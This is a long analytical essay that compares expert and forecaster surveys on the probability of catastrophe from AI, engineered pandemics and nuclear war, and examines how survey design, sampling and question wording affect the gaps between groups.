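Respondents answer the question about extremely bad outcomes on the assumption that HLMI will exist at some point, so their answers need not depend on when it arrives. Suppose a researcher gives a 5% chance of disaster if HLMI arrives. In 2022 she thinks HLMI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2100, and in 2023 she raises that to 80%. Her probability of a disaster from HLMI this century rises from 3% to 4%, but her survey answer is 5% both times.

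Two of the three direct questions about extinction or disempowerment have no deadline, so they are almost as insensitive to timing. Only answers to the version about the next 100 years should clearly change as timelines shorten, and AI Impacts first used that version in 2023. The survey therefore could not measure the most obvious effect of the change in timelines between 2022 and 2023.

Shorter timelines could still raise the risk from HLMI, for instance by leaving less time to make it safe. Many arguments for a high risk also depend on AI improving itself very quickly once it can do research, and opinion about that hardly changed as timelines shortened. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found that the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance within 30 years. The medians were the same in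 2022 and 2023.

Some evidence suggests that short timelines and high risk estimates go together. In all three rounds, people with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than people with one from North America, and in 2023 they also gave a higher median for extinction or disempowerment. But these groups differ in many other ways, and a difference between groups doesn't show that individuals become more worried when their timelines shorten.

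None of this would make researchers less worried, so it doesn't explain why the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Grace and colleagues found that the average combined probability of extremely good and extremely bad outcomes fell slightly, so respondents had moved towards the middle of the scale. Perhaps a year of using chatbots made advanced AI seem more ordinary, or perhaps the two surveys reached different people.

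### Did the 2023 survey reach different people?

In 2022 AI Impacts invited authors from two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more. If authors at the new venues were less worried, the averages could have fallen without anyone changing their mind.

This would require an enormous difference between the venues. About 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML. If 48% of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance, as in 2022, the share among the other 42% of respondents would have to be

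(38% − 0.58 × 48%) ÷ 0.42 ≈ 24%,

or half as large. For the means, the same calculation gives 14% for the old venues and only about 2% for the new ones. Grace and colleagues compared the NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full 2023 sample and found very similar opinions, so the wider set of venues can't account for much of the fall.

The number of people who quit the survey is a more serious problem. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished it, but in 2022 only 73% did, and just 559 of the 738 answered the question about long-run outcomes. If the 179 who didn't answer were less worried than those who did, the 2022 figures were too high. If they were half as likely to give a 10% chance or more, for example, the true share in 2022 would have been about 42%, and more than half of the ten-point fall would disappear.

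Quitting can't explain the whole fall, though. Even if all 179 who quit had answered 0%, the 2022 mean would have been 10.6%, still above 9%. Researchers' estimates therefore probably fell a little, though by less than the difference between the published figures, and there is no sign that they rose.

### Following the same people to 2026

ESPAI recruits new respondents each time, so any change in its results might come from who was recruited. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the LEAP panel, which avoids this problem by questioning the same people repeatedly over three years. The panel's main disadvantage is that people drop out or skip waves, and those who remain may not be typical.

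In the eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute repeated a question from the summer of 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, with credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("the technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9.

Expectations rose modestly in nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters who took part both times. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed (7.18 to 7.25). Among participants, 74% stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than a point, and 11% moved down by more than a point.

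The superforecasters, who had given the lowest estimates of AI's impact among the specialists and forecasters, moved their estimates about twice as far as the experts did and closed roughly half of the gap between the two groups. This isn't a measure of risk, because a larger impact could be good or bad.

The same wave asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a very good professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and, if it does arrive by then, a median date of 2050.

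The experts' forecasts imply an overall probability of AGI by 2050 of only about 40% (0.8 × 50%), though 2050 is easy to misread as the date by which they give it an even chance. Their conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. An overall probability of 50% requires a conditional probability of 62.5%, and interpolating between the two forecasts puts that at around 2057.

This is a decade later than the 2047 that ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI, although HLMI is the harder milestone because it includes physical work. The difference doesn't show that timelines have lengthened since 2023, because LEAP has a different mix of experts and asked when more than half of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists. Someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for years should give a later date. Questions of this kind are easy to misreport, and the Forecasting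 Research Institute corrected its description of an earlier one after readers objected.

### Risk under slow and rapid progress

In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked directly how likely AI is to kill more than 10% of humanity. It asked this for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 (slow progress) and one in which it already matches the best humans by then (rapid progress).

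| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

This design separates two beliefs that ESPAI's questions can't tell apart: how fast AI will improve, and how dangerous it will be at a given speed. With the scenario probabilities that the panel gave in 2025, and a risk of 5% in the middle scenario, the overall risk by 2100 is

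0.28 × 2% + 0.49 × 5% + 0.23 × 10% ≈ 5.3%.

Suppose the experts then see more progress and change the scenario probabilities to 10%, 40% and 50%. The overall risk rises to 7.2%, even though nobody has changed their mind about how dangerous any scenario is. If the institute repeats both sets of questions, it will be able to estimate how much of a future rise in concern comes from faster progress.

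Some of the fivefold difference between the scenarios is probably a real effect of speed, because both optimists and pessimists on the panel wrote that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt. But rapid progress by 2030 would also be evidence about other things, such as how easy it is to build powerful systems and whether governments had tried to restrain companies. The difference is therefore not an estimate of what slowing AI down would achieve, and anyone using it to argue for a pause would need to know how much of it is due to speed.

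The scenarios also end in 2030, while the forecasts run to 2100, so a world with slow progress until 2030 could still get superhuman AI in 2045. The experts seem to have allowed for this, since their median for the slow scenario rises from 0.08% to 1% between 2030 and 2050. The 2% therefore shouldn't be read as the risk from AI that never becomes more than an assistant. The experts also didn't give a figure for the middle scenario, which they had considered the most likely, so the 5% above is only a guess.

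Panellists disagreed about whether a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller accidents to prompt protective rules first. Such accidents seem likely, since the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The prospect of such rules helps explain how people can expect serious harm from AI and still give a low probability of catastrophe.

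### Has the gap narrowed?

The table lists the available medians for both sides by date. The questions differ in the ways described earlier, so the medians do not form a true time series.

| Year | AI researchers and other AI experts | Risk-focused community |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) | – |
| 2019 | 2% (extremely bad outcome) | – |
| 2020 | – | 10% at any time, 5% within 50 years (existential catastrophe due to AI) |
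| 2021 | – | 30% (much worse future because AI systems don't do what was intended) |
| 2022 | 5% (extremely bad outcome) | – |
| 2023 | 5% (extinction or disempowerment within 100 years) | – |
| 2026 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid (AI-related catastrophe by 2100) | 25% (extinction or disempowerment before 2100, any cause) |

Most of the apparent steep rise in the community's figures since 2020 came in the nine months before Bensinger's survey in May 2021. AI can't have become three times as dangerous in that time, so differences in respondents and wording probably mattered more. Bensinger sent his survey directly to the research team at MIRI and to people who had recently left OpenAI, and asked representatives of five other groups to pass it on to colleagues.

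Comparing 2020 with 2026 is more useful. If the yearly risk is constant, the 2020 respondents' estimate of 5% within 50 years is equivalent to about 8% by 2100. The 2026 summit's estimate of 25% for all causes corresponds to roughly 7.5% to 17% for AI alone. The community's estimate may therefore have doubled in six years or stayed about the same.

Whether the gap seems to have grown depends just as much on which survey represents the broader field. The community's 10% in 2020 was five times the 2% that Zhang and colleagues found in 2019, but only twice the 5% from ESPAI in both 2016 and 2022. The later gap, between the summit and ESPAI 2023, is also fivefold, or about threefold after correcting for the summit's wider range of causes. These figures are consistent with no change in the gap, or with moderate growth or shrinkage.

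The two groups' timelines have not clearly converged either, because both moved. In 2022 Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, gave 2040 as her median date for AI that transforms the economy, 20 years before that year's ESPAI date for HLMI. By 2026, the summit attendees' median date for AGI was 2033, 14 years before ESPAI's 2023 date and more than 20 years before LEAP's. The milestones differ, but the risk-focused community has consistently expected powerful AI much sooner than other experts have.

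This disagreement about speed could account for much of the disagreement about risk. Assuming rapid progress, LEAP's median expert gives a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100. Most summit attendees presumably expect something like the rapid scenario, and their 25% is only 1.7 times as high. The comparison is loose, because LEAP asked about mass death rather than extinction or disempowerment, and some of its panellists are close to the risk-focused community.

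Most comparisons for 2026 also rely on a field estimate from 2023, which may be out of date. In that year's ESPAI, 35% of researchers said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% chose faster progress. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The surveys asked different questions, and people can want a slowdown for reasons other than catastrophe, such as jobs or misinformation. But if researchers' estimates of catastrophe have risen along with their support for slowing down, the present gap is smaller than the fivefold difference between the summit and ESPAI.

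## Measuring the gap for engineered pandemics

Nobody appears to have asked a broad sample of virologists or public health researchers how likely an engineered pathogen is to kill everyone, or even a tenth of humanity. Biology has no counterpart to ESPAI, so any figure for the gap between biologists and the risk-focused community is inferred. Existing surveys cover far smaller disasters, on which the two groups seem to agree fairly well. If there is a large gap, it is probably over how likely a terrible outbreak is to end humanity.

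### Estimates from the risk-focused side

The best-known estimates are Ord's 1 in 30 for existential catastrophe and the 2008 conference's 2% for extinction. The XPT produced newer estimates, which Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* compares with the superforecasters' answers. The table shows the medians for 2100.

| Outcome | Biorisk experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
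| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 10.25% | 4% | 2.6 |
| Engineered pathogen kills at least 10% | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills at least 10% | 0.85% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Natural pathogen leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 0.01% | 0.0018% | 5.6 |

Experts and superforecasters disagree more about the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens than about the risk of a catastrophe. The experts' median estimate for extinction is a third of their estimate for a catastrophe, while the superforecasters' is an eightieth of their own catastrophe estimate. Dividing medians is crude, but it suggests that most of the hundredfold gap between the two groups' extinction estimates comes from different views about whether a pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would go on to kill nearly everyone.

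The experts' answers seem inconsistent. They gave a 3% chance of hundreds of millions of deaths by 2100, but their median forecast for the number of bioweapon attacks killing more than 100,000 people by 2050 was zero, both for states and for other attackers. The two forecasts could be consistent if the experts expected the danger to come later or from an accident. Williams suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with the specific routes, or that they had other routes in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen.

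These experts can't represent biologists as a whole. Fourteen of them answered the opening survey, but the 3% and the 1% come from the closing survey, which only seven answered. Even if those seven were a random sample of some larger group, the range from the second-lowest to the second-highest answer would contain that group's median only 87.5% of the time. An interval with at least 95% confidence would have to run from the lowest answer to the highest.

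The 14 weren't a random sample, either. They included eight graduate students and one professor. Six worked in health security and two in technology policy, and none had virology listed as their area. When a reader asked about selection, a member of the team replied that the group was probably more worried than attendees of the Global Health Security Conference would be, given the institute's outreach to existential-risk organisations.

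The same reply said it was unclear how to define a proper sampling frame for biorisk experts. This is difficult because the relevant knowledge is scattered among virologists, epidemiologists, arms control specialists and intelligence analysts. Researchers often settle for small panels. *Improving governance in the age of synthetic biology*, a study of biosafety and biosecurity experts in Germany, Austria and Switzerland, aimed for 8 to 20 participants and found some through referrals.

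Risk-focused researchers disagree with one another. A 2015 report by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, which Williams lists alongside Ord's estimate, put the probability of a similar outcome over a similar period at 0.01%, about 1/330 of Ord's figure. The XPT's general existential-risk experts thought pathogens were less likely than either AI or nuclear war to cause extinction, whereas Ord rates engineered pandemics as about 33 times as dangerous as nuclear war.

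### Surveys of broader groups

Some mainstream experts have been very worried about biological attacks. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, published by US senator Richard Lugar in 2005, collected the views of 85 national security experts on weapons of mass destruction. *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024) later examined the results. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" within five years and 20% within ten. The means were 19.7% and 32.6%.

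Lugar and his staff chose the 132 invitees, and he telephoned some of them to encourage a reply. He warned that the survey was not a scientific poll, but Booker and colleagues found that most later citations left this out. Most respondents answered all of the nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological questions, though few people can be specialists in all four fields. "Numerous" could also mean a few dozen deaths. The survey is still evidence against the idea that only outsiders are alarmed.

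In *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (*Science*, 2015), Boddie, Watson and colleagues argued that anyone judging the security risks of biological research must first work out how likely bioweapons are to threaten national security, an assessment they called "fraught with uncertainty". An attack could threaten national security while killing a tiny fraction of humanity, so this likelihood, too, is very different from the likelihood of extinction.

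A more recent survey reached more people with laboratory experience. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts by 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of an engineering biology consortium, and people from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity. About three quarters had expertise in laboratory biology. The median expert gave a 0.3% chance that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments.

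The experts gave the 0.3% and 1.5% figures in answer to two different questions, so they didn't predict that the risk would rise from one to the other. Most thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but the institute and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025. Taken literally, the experts' forecasts then implied a risk near 1.5%. The experts also thought safeguards could undo most of the increase. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, their median estimate was 1.25%, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

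A later survey suggests that experts didn't settle on the higher figure. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters to estimate the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, though the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%. The median fell to 0.2% after respondents learned that access to AI had not measurably helped novices in a laboratory trial.

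The virologists' median forecast was that 30% of the novices without AI would complete the three main tasks, but only 6.6% did. People with laboratory experience therefore don't always think dangerous work is too hard for amateurs.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) allows a closer comparison with someone near the risk-focused community. Righetti, who works at GovAI, modeled attacks by individuals or very small groups using engineered viruses. His model multiplies the number of people who could make a virus and avoid being caught by the share who would try and by the chance that an attack would start an epidemic. He estimated a 0.15% annual chance of such an epidemic, rising to 1.0% if AI made people with science degrees much more capable. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the work gave medians of 0.1% and 0.6%. They had seen his estimates,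 so their agreement is weak evidence, but his figures are also close to those from the institute's larger survey.

| Survey | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Lugar, 79 security experts | Major biological terrorist attack, "numerous fatalities" | 20% within ten years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic, more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% in 2028; 1.5% if AI matches top virologists |
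| Parry and colleagues, 77 experts and superforecasters | Human-caused outbreak, at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% in 2028, later 0.2% |
| Righetti, 11 reviewers | Epidemic caused by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.1% a year; 0.6% with more capable AI |

### Spillover, accidents and attacks

The survey that best represents working virologists and epidemiologists asked about a past event, the origin of COVID-19. John Halstead, an independent researcher, wanted to know what most experts thought because there was "no hard data" behind the competing claims, as he told *Science* in a remark quoted by Medical Brief. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a US think tank, took on the project, and *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reported the results. Of 1,138 experts invited, 168 gave usable answers,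 a response rate of 15%, the same as ESPAI's.

*Virologists and epidemiologists back natural origin for COVID-19, survey suggests* (Enserink, 2024) describes a survey of respondents from 47 countries. On average, they gave a 77% chance that the virus had jumped naturally from animals and a 21% chance that it came from a laboratory accident. The virologists were less inclined than their colleagues to think that a future pandemic would start with a laboratory accident (8% against 21%). This could reflect their greater knowledge of how laboratories work, their interest in avoiding the blame and new regulations they would face if such accidents were common, or both.

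The survey also checked how closely respondents had followed the debate. Only 22% knew of DEFUSE, a research proposal that features heavily in arguments for a laboratory origin, and a third claimed to know a paper that didn't exist. Someone can be an expert on viruses without having studied this controversy or, presumably, the risk of extinction.

None of this is much evidence about deliberate attacks, which are the risk-focused community's main worry. Ord rates engineered pandemics about 300 times as dangerous as natural ones, and participants at the 2008 conference rated them 40 times as dangerous. The XPT's biorisk experts gave a natural pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity no higher a probability than the superforecasters did. A virologist who says the next pandemic will probably come from an animal isn't disagreeing with any of these people. Whether somebody will try to kill billions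 depends partly on states and terrorists, about whom virologists have no special knowledge.

Claims about the typical attack cause similar confusion, because the probability of extinction depends on the rare exceptions. Jefferson and colleagues (2014), in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, call it a myth that terrorists want biological weapons for mass-casualty attacks. They expect attackers to use imperfect pathogens and crude methods, and to kill far fewer people than the popular scenarios suggest. Someone who expects a hundred attacks this century, of which ninety-nine kill almost nobody and one kills a billion people, could accept that description of a likely attack.

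Time horizons also differ. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience and came away thinking that bioweapons are hard to make and that near-term AI may not make this much easier. Ord's estimate covers a century. Both could be right if the obstacles last another 20 years and then disappear.

### Estimating extinction from smaller events

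Besides the 2008 survey's 2%, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used two calculations that estimate the risk of extinction from evidence about smaller events.

In a risk assessment, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in US research on dangerous pathogens would cause a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that a quarter of the research takes place in the United States. This gave a worldwide chance of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe, a figure they called "somewhat arbitrary".

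Their other calculation assumes that deaths follow a *power law*, which means that each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, earlier research had found a factor of about three. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion people is then

(5 billion)^(−0.5) ≈ 0.000014.

If there is one attack a year, and five billion deaths would have a 10% chance of leading to extinction, the annual risk of extinction is 0.00014%. A similar calculation for war gives 0.00005%.

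| Method | Risk over a century |
|---|---|
| 2008 conference survey, engineered pandemics | 2% (by 2100) |
| Accidents and misuse in pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law for terrorism | 0.014% |
| Power law for war | 0.005% |

The survey figure is at least 140 times as large as any of the calculated ones. The estimate from the terrorism power law may itself be too high. Its formula gives the share of *deadly* attacks that would kill five billion people, but only one of the 42 bioterrorism incidents in the data Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite was deadly. Counting only deadly attacks would make the estimate about 40 times smaller.

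Millett and Snyder-Beattie considered these models conservative because the historical record leaves out the main source of future risk, which is technology that puts advanced bioweapons within reach of many more people. They also warned that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

At the top of the pathogen research model's range, such research would cause an expected 0.8 pandemics per century. For these pandemics alone to produce Ord's 1 in 30 risk (3.3%), about one in 24 would have to be an existential catastrophe, instead of one in 10,000. At the bottom of the range, the expected number is 0.016, so the risk would stay below 2% even if every such pandemic were an existential catastrophe. Anyone who accepts both this lower figure and Ord's estimate must therefore attribute most of the risk to other sources, such as weapons programmes, or to much more dangerous research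 in the future.

A power law can also turn the institute's 2025 survey into a very rough estimate for the broader field. A catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is about 8,000 times as deadly as an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. With the terrorism exponent, it should be about 89 times (√8,000) as rare. If the annual risk of the smaller epidemic is 0.3%, the risk of the catastrophe between 2028 and 2100 is about 0.24%. If the annual risk is 1.5%, the risk of the catastrophe over that period is about 1.2%. The XPT biorisk experts' estimate of 3% is about 12 times the lower figure and 2.5 times the higher one.

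This estimate depends heavily on the exponent. If a tenfold larger epidemic were ten times as rare, instead of three times, the 0.24% would fall to about 0.003%. Nobody knows the right exponent for engineered epidemics, which spread from person to person and may behave quite differently from attacks with nerve gas or anthrax. People who agree on the risk of 100,000 deaths could therefore still differ a hundredfold on the risk of 800 million.

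### Thorstad's criticism and the replies

The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)*, argues that Ord never justifies his estimate of 1 in 30. Thorstad accepts many of the facts in *The Precipice*, such as laboratory escapes, falling costs and weak international controls, but finds no argument connecting them to existential catastrophe. He notes that a thousand-page report on the riskiest kind of pathogen research, commissioned by the US government, modelled a death toll of at most 80 million.

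Thorstad also thinks Ord selects frightening details. Ord describes the Soviet bioweapons programme's 9,000 scientists and its tons of smallpox and plague. Thorstad adds a bioweapons expert's judgement that the programme never produced a weapon that would have changed the outcome of even one battle. Ord, like Millett and Snyder-Beattie, also writes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to destroy humanity. Thorstad says this is false. He argues that even if it were true, it would establish only a motive, and Ord needs to show that such groups will have the means.

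This criticism undermines the precision of Ord's figure, because nothing in the passages Thorstad quotes would lead a neutral reader to 1 in 30 instead of 1 in 3,000. It doesn't establish a lower number. Thorstad also gives too little support for his claim that most experts are "deeply skeptical". He quotes individual specialists and papers such as the one by Jefferson and colleagues, but gives no count of expert opinion. The claim may well be true, though the only group of biorisk experts with a published median estimate for extinction put it at 1%, about a third of Ord's figure.

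A reader replied to Thorstad that amateur biology in 2085 could be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that nobody can have empirical evidence about it yet. The Soviet programme's record is also limited as evidence about the future, because the programme relied on the science of its time. Another reader answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect isn't obvious. This reader added that Ord's step from current trends to 3% still looked ad hoc.

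The first reader's point explains why an absence of past disasters isn't very reassuring, but it could support almost any estimate. Anyone defending 3% over 0.03% would need to say which obstacles technology will remove, roughly when, and why defences won't keep pace.

### The argument from secrecy

People who work on biological risk often reply that they can't make that case publicly. A convincing account of how to kill billions of people could help somebody do it, so specialists treat such details as *information hazards*. If the best evidence is secret, the published arguments will look weaker than the full case, and outsiders will underestimate the risk.

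Because of the concern, the XPT's organisers kept the questions on biological catastrophe and extinction out of the main tournament. Participants answered them in surveys before and after it, without writing down their reasons. Between the two surveys, the superforecasters' estimate of the risk of extinction from engineered pathogens fell about tenfold, while the experts' rose slightly. Secrecy may have kept the experts from making their best case. But it can't fully explain the gap, because the questions about natural pathogens had the same restriction and the two groups almost agreed on the risk of catastrophe from those.

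Crawford, Adamson and Ladish describe how the rule works for newcomers to the subject. People tell them to stay away and end the discussion by crying "Info hazard!", but nobody can explain why. Newcomers then have to decide how much to trust people whose evidence they can't see.

That newcomer should infer very little from silence alone. Suppose specialists who knew of a workable method would refuse to discuss it 90% of the time, and specialists who knew of none would still refuse 60% of the time out of general caution. By Bayes' rule, a refusal then multiplies the odds that a method exists by only 1.5. Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a virologist who could explain why a feared method would fail may never hear about it, or may not be free to publish the explanation.

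Some of the evidence doesn't need to be secret. In the trial that Parry and colleagues asked about, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether 153 novices could carry out laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, and published the success rates. A confidential survey of people who already know the dangerous methods, including government defence scientists with no connection to the risk-focused community, could indirectly test whether the remaining secret evidence explains the high estimates. That explanation would be credible if the respondents also gave extinction a 1% to 3% chance, but not if their answers were closer to the superforecasters' 0.01%.

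## Measuring the gap for nuclear war

Existential-risk researchers don't seem to be more worried about nuclear war than nuclear specialists are. When both groups answered the same questions about mass death and extinction, their medians were close, and Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is lower than the specialists'.

People often treat three questions as one: whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon, whether a nuclear war will kill millions, and whether it will end humanity. Pollsters usually ask nuclear specialists about use or a large war, while existential-risk researchers mostly publish estimates of extinction. In the 2005 Lugar survey, the median security expert gave a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. That is 200 times Toby Ord's 0.1% estimate for existential catastrophe, but the two estimates are compatible because they concern different events.

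*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) lists the earlier expert surveys, including one by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and one by the think tank Project for Study of the 21st Century (PS21). The table adds the paper's own result.

| Survey | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Tetlock 1997, 11 nuclear experts | Use in combat by 2047 | 29% |
| Lugar 2005, 79 security experts | Nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
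| PS21 2015, 50 security experts | Nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 5% |
| XPT 2022, about a dozen nuclear experts | More than 10% of humanity killed by 2100 | 8% |
| XPT 2022, the same experts | Fewer than 5,000 people left by 2100 | 0.55% |
| Williams and colleagues 2024, 110 nuclear experts | More than 10 million killed by 2045 | 5% |

Elsewhere in their report, Williams and colleagues also give the PS21 median as 6.8%, but that figure may be the mean. Only the XPT included a question about extinction.

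### Will anyone use a nuclear weapon?

The Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 447 strategists and foresight specialists in November and December 2025. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026), in *Welcome to 2036*, report that 22% of them expected a state or terrorist group to use nuclear weapons within ten years, down from 48% a year earlier. The respondents came from 72 countries but, according to the council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026), all belonged to its own network.

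The 22% is a share of people, not a probability. If all 447 had thought the chance was 20%, presumably none would have said they expected it to happen. An experiment in Peterson, Powers and Tierney (2025), *TRIP Snap Poll 22 Report*, shows how far apart the two measures can be. The pollsters asked US scholars of international relations whether China would use force against Taiwan in the next year. Of those who could answer yes, no or don't know, 5% said yes, while those who answered on a 100-point scale gave an average of 30.

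The fall from 48% to 22% is also hard to interpret. One expert commenting on the results suggested that respondents had become less worried about Russia using nuclear weapons in Ukraine. But the share expecting North Korea to use them fell from 24% to 10%, and the share expecting terrorists to do so fell from 19% to 8%. Reduced worry about Ukraine doesn't easily explain those changes, so the council may have reached different people or asked the question differently.

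A 2024 poll represents the broader field better, because its organisers tried to contact every international relations scholar in the United States (Tierney 2024, *Snap Poll 19 Report*). More than 700 scholars estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons in Ukraine within two years, and 74% put it at 20% or less (Good Authority 2024, *Would Russia use nuclear weapons in Ukraine?*). Specialists in international security were less worried, with 19% giving a chance above 20%, compared with 28% of other scholars. If people went into security studies because they feared nuclear war, specialists should be more worried than other scholars. However, women were much more worried than men (43% against 20%), so a different balance of men and women could explain part of the difference between specialists and other scholars.

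Nuclear "use" can also mean an explosion that kills nobody. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops at which 36 forecasters and specialists considered crises between the United States and Russia, China or North Korea. The organisers counted any detonation outside a country's own territory as use, including a test over the sea. Participants generally thought a test or demonstration was the most likely way a conflict would turn nuclear, and that the United States probably wouldn't respond to one with a nuclear weapon. Someone could therefore expect nuclear use soon and still think mass death very unlikely.

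### Will a nuclear war kill millions?

The study by Williams and colleagues, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, is the largest survey of nuclear experts on this question. They found experts through professional organisations, staff pages and the author lists of reports. They also asked prospective participants to name two people who would agree with their views on nuclear risk and two who wouldn't. They emailed 514 people and reached others through advertisements. Of the 239 who registered, 171 had enough experience, usually at least five years, and 110 completed the first survey. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on the study's two surveys, compared with 15 minutes for ESPAI.

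The experts' median probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045 was 5%, compared with 1% for the superforecasters and 10% for a sample of the US public. The middle half of the experts' answers ran from 1% to 18.5%, a range wider than the difference between their median and either of the other two.

Differences between kinds of expert were small or uncertain:

- Experts with government affiliations tended to give lower estimates and those at advocacy organisations higher ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.
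- Years of experience made no significant difference.
- Experts who considered deterrence inherently fragile had a higher median, but again not significantly so.
- Experts who chose to answer questions about the Korean Peninsula thought it more likely to be the cause of a nuclear catastrophe than other experts did (28% against 20%). There was no significant difference of this kind for the other three regions tested.

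The result for government staff is weak evidence that secret information doesn't make the danger look worse. However, the Carnegie Endowment cites the journalist Bob Woodward's account of an alarming US intelligence assessment from 2022, which gave a 50% chance that Vladimir Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. That estimate was for nuclear use in one situation, not for a war that kills millions.

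The experts' answers aren't very consistent. Their median was 1% for a deliberate detonation before 2030, excluding tests, and 1.3% for one launched in the mistaken belief that an attack was under way. At a constant yearly risk, these add up to about 8% by 2045. Their 5% for a catastrophe would mean that more than half of such detonations lead to at least 10 million deaths. But the median expert also said that knowing a deliberate detonation would happen by 2030 would only quadruple their estimate of catastrophe, which suggests about a 20% chance that a detonation leads to one. Medians for different questions needn't come from the same people, and some experts may expect more danger after 2030, but the 5% is still probably only a rough figure.

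The Carnegie Endowment also found an "extraordinary level of uncertainty" among its participants. It mentions eight forecasters with excellent records who, in March 2022, estimated the chance of dying in London from a Russian nuclear weapon over the following month. Their highest estimate was four million times the lowest.

### The same questions for both groups

The XPT allows a direct comparison. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these medians:

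| Outcome | Nuclear experts | General existential-risk experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nuclear weapon kills more than 1,000 people by 2030 | 4.5% | 9% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons kill more than 10% of humanity by 2100 | 8% | 7.24% | 4% |
| Nuclear weapons leave fewer than 5,000 people by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.7% | 0.074% |

The existential-risk experts' median estimate for nuclear weapons use is twice the nuclear experts', but the medians are based on only five and four people, respectively. The two groups' medians for catastrophe and extinction, each based on about a dozen or more people, are close. The groups may share some of the same outlook, though, because many of the tournament's experts had links to effective altruism.

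The nuclear experts' 0.55% estimate of extinction is 5.5 times Ord's, although a reader of the institute's announcement expected those links to produce a lower estimate, closer to his. The superforecasters considered nuclear weapons about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction, which reverses Ord's ranking of the two risks.

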